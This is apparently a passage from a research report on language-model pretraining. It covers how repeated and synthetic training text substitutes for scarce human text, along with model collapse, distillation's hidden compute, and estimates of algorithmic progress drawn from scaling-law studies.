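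Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P by about 70 percent, to 0.007. The stronger setting gives a worse result in a single pass, so developers with plenty of text had no reason to use it.

A second weakness of the 2022 law is that its size and text terms are simply added, which implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model as much as that of a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, showed that this is wrong when text is scarce. They tuned the training of models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and the benefit of more text grew with the size of the model. Their law, SoftQ, combines the two terms:

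L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

More text hardly matters for a very small model, where the first term in the bracket dominates, and more parameters hardly matter for a very large one, where the second does. The constant ρ sets how abrupt the change between the two is. The team fitted both laws to the smaller datasets and used them to predict the results on 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the 2022 form.

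Xu and colleagues also tried hiding random tokens from the model during part of its training. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Weight decay itself helped much more, lowering the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Giving ordinary models enough weight decay also removed most of the large advantage that some earlier studies had reported for diffusion language models on scarce text. Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden words.

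These studies can appear to disagree about how many passes are best. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) attributes much of the conflict to what each experiment holds constant. When every model had a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number on web text stayed near four at every size. Scarce text set a hard limit for these models, which were trained without weight decay. On 500 million distinct tokens, the fitted loss was lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any further compute within the tested range raised the fitted loss.

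The order of the repeats also matters. Models trained on each portion of the text many times in a row did far worse than models trained on it once per pass. Code could be repeated less than prose before performance suffered, probably because code is more predictable.

### From small experiments to frontier models

All of these experiments are tiny compared with frontier training runs. The largest run by Muennighoff and colleagues used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated stock of human-written text is nearly 200,000 times as large.

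The worked example shows that the value of extra compute depends heavily on the choice of scaling law. For each increase in compute on a fixed 15 trillion tokens, the table below gives the increase that would reach the same loss if the amount of text could grow too. All columns use the 2022 constants. The third column applies the effective-text formula, and the fourth adds the simple penalty with P = 0.023. In both, the developer splits compute optimally between model size and passes over the text.

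| Rise in compute | One pass, larger model | Repeats lose value | Repeats add a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.7-fold | 9.6-fold | 9.4-fold |
| 100-fold | 20-fold | 78-fold | 35-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 36-fold | 460-fold | 36-fold |

For the first tenfold rise, which takes about a year and a half at the usual growth rate, repetition makes up for nearly all of the missing text under both laws. By the thousandfold rise, the two laws differ by more than a factor of ten. Under the effective-text formula, the best plan is to train a model of 5.6 trillion parameters on about 18 passes through the text. Under the penalty law, that plan would incur a penalty of 0.15, almost as much as the model could gain from unlimited size and text together, so a single pass is best again. Strong weight decay would help. With P = 0.007, and ignoring the harm that weight decay does in a single pass, repetition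 could achieve at most the equivalent of about a 90-fold rise.

Neither column is a reliable prediction. Lovelace and colleagues use a more elaborate penalty with four constants, which fits their own runs best. For the 18-pass plan, it gives a penalty of about 28, although a model that guesses at random has a loss of only about 10. A law that fits hundreds of small runs almost perfectly can still give impossible results when extrapolated this far.

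*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a more pessimistic extrapolation. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that repeated text loses its value sooner in larger models and in models that already have a lot of text per parameter. If the trend continues, four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should be trained with fewer. By their fitted constants, repeating 15 trillion tokens could never benefit a model of 100 billion parameters more than about 3 trillion new tokens would. The formula from 2023 puts that maximum at 225 trillion.

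Chai and Xiong found almost the opposite. In their runs, a second pass over the same text was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text, and model size hardly mattered. For a model of 360 million parameters with plenty of text, the law by Qin and colleagues gives about 80 percent, so the two studies nearly agree where both have measurements. They disagree only when the trend is extended to models hundreds of times larger. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs directly with runs on new text, whereas Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted law, which can turn small errors in the loss into large errors in the value of a token.

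The largest direct test also supports the milder view. For the model with 8.7 billion parameters and four passes, the law by Qin and colleagues implies a loss about 2 percent higher than with new text, but the measured difference was 0.5 percent. This is only a rough check because the two teams used different text and settings, and one model of that size is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. Many frontier models are also sparse, so they may tolerate less repetition.

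More compute may also make it worth using the web text that quality filters reject, which the estimate of 300 trillion tokens leaves out. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares a sample of 670 million unfiltered tokens with five filtered versions. The unfiltered text gave the worst models with little compute, but the best ones with enough compute and many passes. Large models even benefited from adding documents with their words in random order. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that leaving the pool unfiltered could become the best choice from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 20 times the compute of the training run at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to be used up, so the rejected text would become worth using about two years after the shortage.

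If the gains measured by Kim and colleagues hold at the frontier, compute remains useful after new text runs out, but less so. They have some reason to expect the gains to hold, because the advantage stayed above fivefold on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for the different recipes fall at nearly the same rate. At the rate of exchange calculated above, multiplying compute by five each year would have the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by 1.5, whereas compute-optimal training calls for multiplying it by 2.2.

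Strong weight decay can double data efficiency with hardly any extra compute per pass, but a developer can adopt it only once. With demand for text growing 2.2-fold a year, a doubling delays the date when text runs out by less than a year, and the full 5.17-fold gain would delay it by about two years.

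## Text written by models as training data

A developer who runs short of human writing can also spend compute on synthetic data, which is text or tasks produced by a model. The developer can have a model rephrase existing documents, or have it attempt problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Another method is distillation, in which a stronger model (the teacher) writes text to train a weaker one (the student).

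These methods differ in where their information comes from. Rephrasing draws on the source document, checking adds the result of the check, and distillation passes on what the teacher learned from its own training text. Strictly speaking, a method extends the data supply only if it adds information missing from the student's existing text. Rewriting can help even without new information, because a model does not learn everything in a text by training on it repeatedly. Most experiments mix these effects, since the model that rewrites a document has usually been trained on far more text than the student.

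### Rephrasing a limited text

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compares rephrasing training text with repeating it. The team continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76 percent accuracy. Ten passes over a single rephrasing gave 27.39 percent, and one pass over ten different rephrasings gave 28.94 percent. A model trained repeatedly on one sentence can memorise its wording, whereas ten rephrasings share little except the fact. But most of the gain came with the first rephrasing, so variety is probably not the whole explanation.

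Recall of encyclopedia facts is also the task that rephrasing should help most. Moonshot rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice, and its report lists factual errors and scaling to large datasets as unsolved problems.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* shows how quickly the gains from rewriting text run out. The team trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, along with up to 32 versions of each document that a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia. The rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much web text. The team expected little further gain beyond 32 versions. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the multiple from 1.48 to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between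 the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

Llama 3.1 was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so the student may simply have picked up some of its knowledge. The team's best evidence against this is that a student five times as large gained more from the same rewrites, although it had less to learn from Llama 3.1.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They set aside 5 billion tokens of web text and pre-trained a rewriter the same size as the student on those tokens alone. They then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so little outside knowledge could enter. For a student with 3 billion parameters, the loss got worse after three passes over the original text alone. Mixing in rewrites gave a lower loss at every compute budget, and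 the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at the smallest budget to 71 percent at the largest.

The budgets in this experiment ranged from 3 to 24 passes' worth of compute. They included the compute used to write the new text but not the one pass used to pre-train the rewriter. Adding that pass would raise the smallest budget by a third and the largest by 4 percent, so this omission does not explain the result at large budgets. At this scale, a developer can turn compute into useful training text with almost no help from a stronger model.

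Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains. They trained a small generator to rephrase documents or turn them into questions and answers for a student model, and rewarded it for staying faithful to the source and covering material the student had not yet learned. A student with 2 billion parameters had 4 billion tokens of original text, a tenth of the compute-optimal amount. Judged by nine benchmarks, repeating the original text was equivalent to having a certain amount of new text, and using the generated text was equivalent to having 3.4 times that amount. With the generated text, the student's average score was 58.6 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for a model trained on 70 billion tokens of new text.

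That comparison is less impressive when broken down by benchmark. The student was ahead on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test (47.3 percent against 41.7), but behind on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage (53.9 against 56.5). Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with questions and answers. Faithfulness clearly mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the reward for it cut the text's estimated worth from 34 billion new tokens to 14 billion.

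### Mixing rewritten and natural text

In the largest systematic study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained only on web text. But on the larger datasets, models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent.

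The web text in this study was unfiltered, so rephrasing also did some of the cleaning that developers normally do with filters. The speed-up would probably be smaller compared with training on a well-filtered dataset. Natural text was also plentiful, so the study measured how fast a model learns and did not test how much it can learn from a fixed amount of text.

Training text rewritten by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text rewritten by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion parameters brought no further improvement and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that the benefit of a larger rewriter starts to level off at 8 billion parameters. These results suggest that models trained on the text were not mainly absorbing the rewriter's knowledge, because the largest rewriter should then have been the best.

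Researchers disagree about whether paraphrased text still helps when the model trained on it is large. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases, like repeated text, become less useful as the model grows. Extrapolating from their small models, they predicted that paraphrases would be ineffective from 7 billion parameters. Their constants imply that, for a model of that size with 20 tokens of text per parameter, no amount of paraphrasing would help more than adding about 3 percent more new text.

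As counterevidence, Roberts and colleagues cite a student model with 22 billion parameters, which they trained with 10²² FLOP in a separate experiment with plentiful natural text. Their rewriter was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Test text | Student, natural text only | Student, 32 percent rewrites | Rewriter |
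|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Encyclopedia articles (WikiText-103) | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| Forum posts (100 subreddits) | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Program code (100 languages) | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The average improved by 7 percent, but a third of that gain came from program code. The student's natural text was educational web pages with little code, while SmolLM2 had been trained on a lot of it. On the eight sources of ordinary web, encyclopedia, news and scientific text, the gain averaged less than 1 percent. The rewrites in this experiment probably helped mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, so the result does little to refute Qin and colleagues, who tested their students on the same kind of text they had trained them on.

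### Generating solutions and checking them

Checking a model's output can add information that was in neither the source text nor the model. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, and a program can recognise the right answer. The model could not have identified the correct attempt beforehand. If a solution passes with probability p, learning that it passed gives −log₂ p bits of information, or 6.6 bits here. The check adds almost no information on a problem that the model always solves, and it yields no usable solution to one that the model never solves.

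Obtaining this information takes compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if a fraction p of attempts succeed, producing one correct solution takes about 1/(3p) times as much compute as training on that solution. At one success in a hundred, that is about 33 times as much. A developer can keep producing data this way as long as there are suitable problems with reliable checks, which exist for much of mathematics and programming but not for most writing. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of signal to adjust a model directly, without first building a dataset.

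*EHR-Complex* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, gives an example that also involves distillation. Its developers had Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answer questions by querying a database, and kept 6,000 solutions whose final answers exactly matched verified ones. They then trained two smaller models on these solutions. The smaller models could learn from Kimi's way of working, the database's replies and the answer key. This kind of check covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can still pass.

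If generated text isn't checked, the generator's mistakes end up in the training data. Kang and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters did notably worse than models trained on web text, although making the chapters one-third of the training data did help after about 20 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes generating mathematical training text from web documents. Gains on a mathematics benchmark levelled off near 300 billion tokens, which is a thousandth of the estimated stock of human-written text, though the generated text covers only one subject.

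Generated text can also combine several documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how developers prepared 3.83 million research questions and had an agent answer questions by searching the models' pre-training text. The resulting conversations became training data. They contain connections between documents that the original text did not state, but the facts still come from that text or from the model that wrote the answers.

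### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that had a much larger training run can save most of the compute the student would otherwise need. In his essay for Epoch AI on software progress, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters, and its training took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

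Training DistilBERT took about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student is counted. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute. If BERT's compute were divided equally among ten such students, each would account for 13 percent of that compute, with 10 percent for its share of the teacher and 3 percent for its own training.

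A company that can already use someone else's teacher model needs only the 3 percent, so the low figure is the right one for estimating how much compute competitors need to catch up. An estimate for the first developer to reach a capability has to include the teacher's compute. Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match that run's capability but doesn't let another 10²⁵ FLOP run exceed it.

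A student can still outperform its teacher if it has something else to learn from. In the experiment with SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the student had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the student also trained on natural text and had 13 times as many parameters, so the rewrites alone did not produce the advantage. Counting SmolLM2's pre-training would raise the student's total compute from 10²² to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than SmolLM2's.

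Writing the text also takes compute. Roberts and colleagues count four operations per rewriter parameter for each rewritten token, two for reading the source and two for writing. The mixture that Kang and colleagues found to be five to ten times faster used a rewriter with 7 billion parameters. For a student with 1 billion parameters, rewriting a third of the tokens multiplies total compute by about 2.6, which reduces the advantage to between two and four times. For a student with 100 billion parameters, the same rewriting would add less than 2 percent. For frontier models, leaving out the teacher's pre-training is therefore a larger omission than leaving out the rewriting.

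South Korea's A.X K2, for instance, was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens that included synthetic data from what the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) calls "stronger open-source models". The 6ND formula counts the compute used to train A.X K2 on those tokens, but not the compute used to train the models that wrote the synthetic ones. A chart of capability against training compute will therefore show such a model as more efficient than it is, and published dataset sizes make this error hard to correct.

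This bias should be largest for developers who follow the frontier, because they have stronger models to learn from. It can also affect the frontier, since a company may train a very large model and use it mainly to teach a cheaper one. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

### Model collapse

If models can learn from other models' text, the process could in principle repeat indefinitely. Shumailov and colleagues seemed to rule this out with a well-known result, which they named "model collapse" in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. A model learns from real data and generates a dataset, the next model learns from that dataset, and so on. Performance degrades over the generations, and rare material disappears first. For example, a word that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million tokens,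 and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the word.

In reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) changed the design so that each new model learned from the original real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far. In simple linear models, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to a wider range of statistical models.

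Some researchers still expected harm from any lasting share of synthetic data. In one experiment, as little as 1 percent synthetic data damaged a small model trained on children's stories. *Position* (2025) objects that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but not required. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies the more realistic case where developers keep collecting new real data, and derives how much weight that data needs. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some authors use "collapse" only when error grows without limit, while others use it whenever synthetic data makes a model worse than real data would.

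The original experimental design for testing collapse discards the real text, which developers do not normally do. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from mixing in rephrased text, but their results with textbook-style text partly matched the predictions of collapse. They tested only one generation, so their experiments could not have shown slow losses over several generations.

Avoiding collapse is also a much weaker result than extending the data supply. Even with accumulated data, later models in the linear case have up to 1.64 times the error of the first. Training on their own unchecked output never improves these models, because the fitting method already extracts everything it can from the real data. Language models don't learn everything they could from their training text, so rephrasing it can help them. But that gain must end once the model has learned what the source text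 contains, unless a checker or a teacher adds information.

### Evidence at the size of a frontier corpus

No public experiment shows whether synthetic data can extend a frontier-sized corpus. Roberts and colleagues tested a rewriter trained on the same text, but used 5 billion tokens, a sixty-thousandth of the estimated 300 trillion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) selected its rephrasing method by training models on 21 billion tokens at a time, although the resulting dataset has 486 billion. Moonshot used rephrased text in Kimi K2's full training run, but published a comparison with repeated passes over the original text only for an early version and one kind of text.

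The small experiments also conflict on whether larger models benefit more from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger students tolerated less of it, while the student five times as large in the 200-million-token experiment gained more from it. If the measured gains of 1.48 to 3.4 times over repetition did apply to the whole stock of text, and demand grew 2.2-fold a year, text would run out between six months and a year and a half later.

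Writing the text for a proper test would take relatively little compute. In the worked example, where a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, a rewriter with 8 billion parameters could rephrase every document once using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5 percent of the training run. Most of the compute would go to training two or more frontier-sized students on different versions of the same text. Large developers may have made such comparisons at smaller sizes before deciding how much synthetic text to use, but they have little reason to publish the results.

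## What algorithmic progress has consisted of

A developer who runs short of text or compute can still look for better ways to use what is available. How much this helps depends on how fast software improves and whether that progress can continue without more compute and text.

In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress. Each estimate is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. The 2024 study of pre-training by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives a factor of 3. A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which combined many benchmarks into one score, gives 6, and an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 gives 16. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

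Training compute itself grows about fivefold a year. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow at each rate, and what share of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would come from software.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share from software |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 30 percent |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41 percent |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53 percent |
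| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59 percent |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 63 percent |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 71 percent |

The 2024 study implies that compute is the main driver of progress and Ho's guess implies that it is software, but the evidence is too weak to choose between them.

### Two ways to measure the rate

Researchers can estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plotting those models' training compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to the points is the rate.

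Few models qualify at each capability level, so a single unusual pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed falls fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year. In the analysis that gives a 16-fold annual decline, the rates for different capability levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Their median is 16, and their weighted average is nearly 60. This method also measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists, so distillation from stronger models raises the rate.

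A simpler comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU. According to Ho's survey, the difference corresponds to algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

The alternative is to fit a formula to capability, compute and date together. Ho and colleagues used

S = k × ln C + b

where S is a model's capability score, C is its training compute and b is the quality of its software. They took k from the three families of Llama models and got 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants only last year's score can therefore lower ln C by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, which divides the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

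Small errors in k change the estimated rate a lot because k is in the exponent. With the Llama 2 family alone, k is 0.20 and the rate is about 4, while with Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and the rate is about 20. Including the uncertainty in the trend widens the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

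### Differences in software between developers

In the 2024 study's scaling law, effective model size and effective data grow with the calendar date alone. This wrongly treats all developers in a given year as having equally good software. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even within one company.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this assumption can distort the rate. Keeping only the text term of the scaling law, the loss is

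L = B/(D × e^(rt + ε))^β

where r is the yearly rate of progress, t is the number of years and ε is a developer's lead over the average. Researchers can see L, D and t, but not ε. The fit gives them β and the combined trend β × r, and they divide the trend by β to get r.

These estimates can be biased because developers choose how much text to use after they have seen how good their software is. If those with the best software also use the most text, the estimate of β includes some of the software's effect and is too high, while the estimate of r is too low. If developers with good software use only a modest amount of text because that is enough to lead the field, the errors go the other way.

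Experiments that hold software fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's data gave about 0.04. Calculating r involves dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make r nine times too large. If the same correction applied to the whole threefold yearly rate, growth would fall to only 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β may differ for many other reasons. The 2024 team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

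To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated developers with a true rate of 45 percent a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. The method estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between a developer's lead and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much software varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. The direction of the real error is also unknown, so the objection widens the range of possible rates but doesn't show that progress is slow.

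The 2025 method avoids part of this problem, because models in one Llama family have the same software. Researchers can avoid more of it by running experiments in which they set both the software and the compute.

### Old and new designs at different scales

OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Both are Transformers, a 2017 design in which the model relates each token directly to all the tokens before it.

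In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one at a time. Moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range, had given a 1.87-fold gain. A newer way to encode each token's position had given a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of training schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

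Undoing four improvements together had a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 3.43, but the measured combined gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 if calculated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues think the parts of a design work best with others of the same generation. Testing improvements one at a time therefore exaggerates their combined effect.

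The team then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the usual design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute multiplier was 6.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 2026 revision of the paper gives 7.9 and 29.

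In both designs, loss falls as a power of compute, but it falls faster in the Transformer, so the multiplier grows with compute. In these measurements, it became about four times as large when compute rose 30-fold, or roughly 2.6 times as large for each tenfold rise.

The other large gain came when developers dropped Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule for dividing compute and began increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the published scaling laws to calculate the gain. The two rules perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the newer rule does increasingly better beyond it.

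Extended to larger runs, the multipliers relative to an LSTM are as follows.

| Change | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | 2 × 10²³ FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Equal growth of model and text | 3.7 | almost 10 |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |

The compute levels follow the trend for notable models in Epoch AI's database. The largest training runs use far more compute, and Grok 4 used 2,500 times the 2025 level. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 89 percent of the gain up to 2023 and 91 percent up to 2025. The revised paper lowers the total gain up to 2023 to a factor of 3,360 and the two improvements' share of it to 88 percent.

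### Progress that comes from larger runs

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, larger training runs make software appear to progress even if nobody invents anything. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only increased the size of their training runs each year, an LSTM would have needed a growing multiple of the Transformer's compute to match its performance. A researcher using the LSTM as the reference would therefore have recorded algorithmic progress every year.

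Gundlach and colleagues quantified this by considering a series of modern sparse Transformers with identical software and steadily growing compute. The models' efficiency improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a dense Transformer, because sparsity gives a constant twofold advantage in this calculation. In orders of magnitude, 63 percent a year is nearly half the rate in the 2024 study. Growth in compute alone could therefore account for a large part of what that study attributed to better algorithms.

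The gain is much smaller for a developer whose compute stays the same. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, compares the 21,400-fold gain with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so the gain in the years since has been much smaller.

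Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the role of scale. They give mixture of experts a constant multiplier of two, based on earlier publications. Forethought cites two studies with larger multipliers, 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The size of the gain differs between the studies, but in both it grows with compute.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

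Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP. The LSTM runs by Gundlach and colleagues all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the multiplier of 725 depends on extrapolating curves by more than five orders of magnitude.

A rough extrapolation, using a straight line on a logarithmic chart through the two measured multipliers, 6.3 and 26, gives a multiplier of about 5,800 at the 2023 level of compute. If the higher measurement had been 20 instead of 26, the result would be only about 1,600, so an error of a quarter in one small experiment would change the answer by a factor of 3.5.

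Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to many runs, so their result is less fragile than this. But their revision halved the total while changing the small-scale multipliers only slightly. In the revised paper they also tested the extrapolation directly, and the total was between 485 and 35,860 in one test and between 17 and 2.16 million in another.

The LSTM's settings are another source of error. Switching off dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, a large improvement. Developers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. With better LSTM settings, the gap between the two architectures might grow more slowly.

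Other evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure Transformers and hybrids with LSTM parts as the amount of data increased. The extrapolated multiplier for 2017 models is 91, somewhat above the 60 in the 2024 study and the 20 to 50 that Sanderson and colleagues estimated in 2025.

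The multiplier grew about fourfold within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the claim that it depends on scale is well supported at small sizes. We don't know how far that dependence continues at larger sizes, so the share of past progress that came from larger runs is also uncertain. Ho raises the same doubt in his survey and adds that the original paper's gain of 2.2-fold a year is far below his own guess of 10-fold a year. Unless his guess is too high, post-training and better text must account for the difference.

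### Better text and better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments cannot measure what better text contributed. An experiment from September 2026 measured this by varying the text and the model separately. The researchers chose one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of these recipes and datasets.

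The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's and differed in model design, optimiser and training schedule. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a crawl of the wider web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

The researchers trained models with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best way to split each budget between model size and amount of training text. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not compare losses because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on.

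At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset had a compute multiplier of 12.0, or 51 percent a year. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7, or 24 percent a year. The two improvements seemed largely independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

The recipe and the text can affect the score independently without their savings in compute multiplying. If the savings multiplied, changing both would cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7 = 44. The measured gain was 57 percent a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements to the model. Part of the shortfall here may be noise, since most combinations had only one training run.

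The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset containing many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with the everyday multiple-choice questions used as the benchmark, and a programming test might have reversed the order. The best learning rate also differs between recipes, and the researchers could do only limited tuning.

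They also expected filtering to matter less for large models, because a large model can absorb useless material and still learn the rest, while a small one has little room for it. Grok 4's training run was 50 million times as large as the largest one here. The extrapolation by Mohri and colleagues, in which unfiltered text eventually becomes the best choice, also suggests that filtering matters less at larger scales.

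Better recipes may yield more than a 3.7-fold gain at the frontier. Some of the changes since 2019 mainly prevent large runs from failing, and a small experiment captures almost none of that benefit. The experiment also starts with a Transformer and uses the best division of compute for every recipe, so it leaves out both of the large scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Their 725-fold gain from a new design is therefore compatible with the experiment's 3.7-fold gain from six years of better recipes.

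### An account of progress since the Transformer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by about a factor of ten, or 30 percent a year. The estimate excludes the Transformer itself and the corrected division of compute. He attributes a factor of two to three to mixture of experts, at most 1.5 to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another two to changes they did not test.

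Byrnes treats the remaining sources of progress separately. Better data has clearly helped, though he cannot estimate how much. Reinforcement learning, image processing and methods that let models read longer documents are hard to express as savings in compute. Programmers also keep improving how well training software uses the chips, but these gains can continue only until the chips are fully used.

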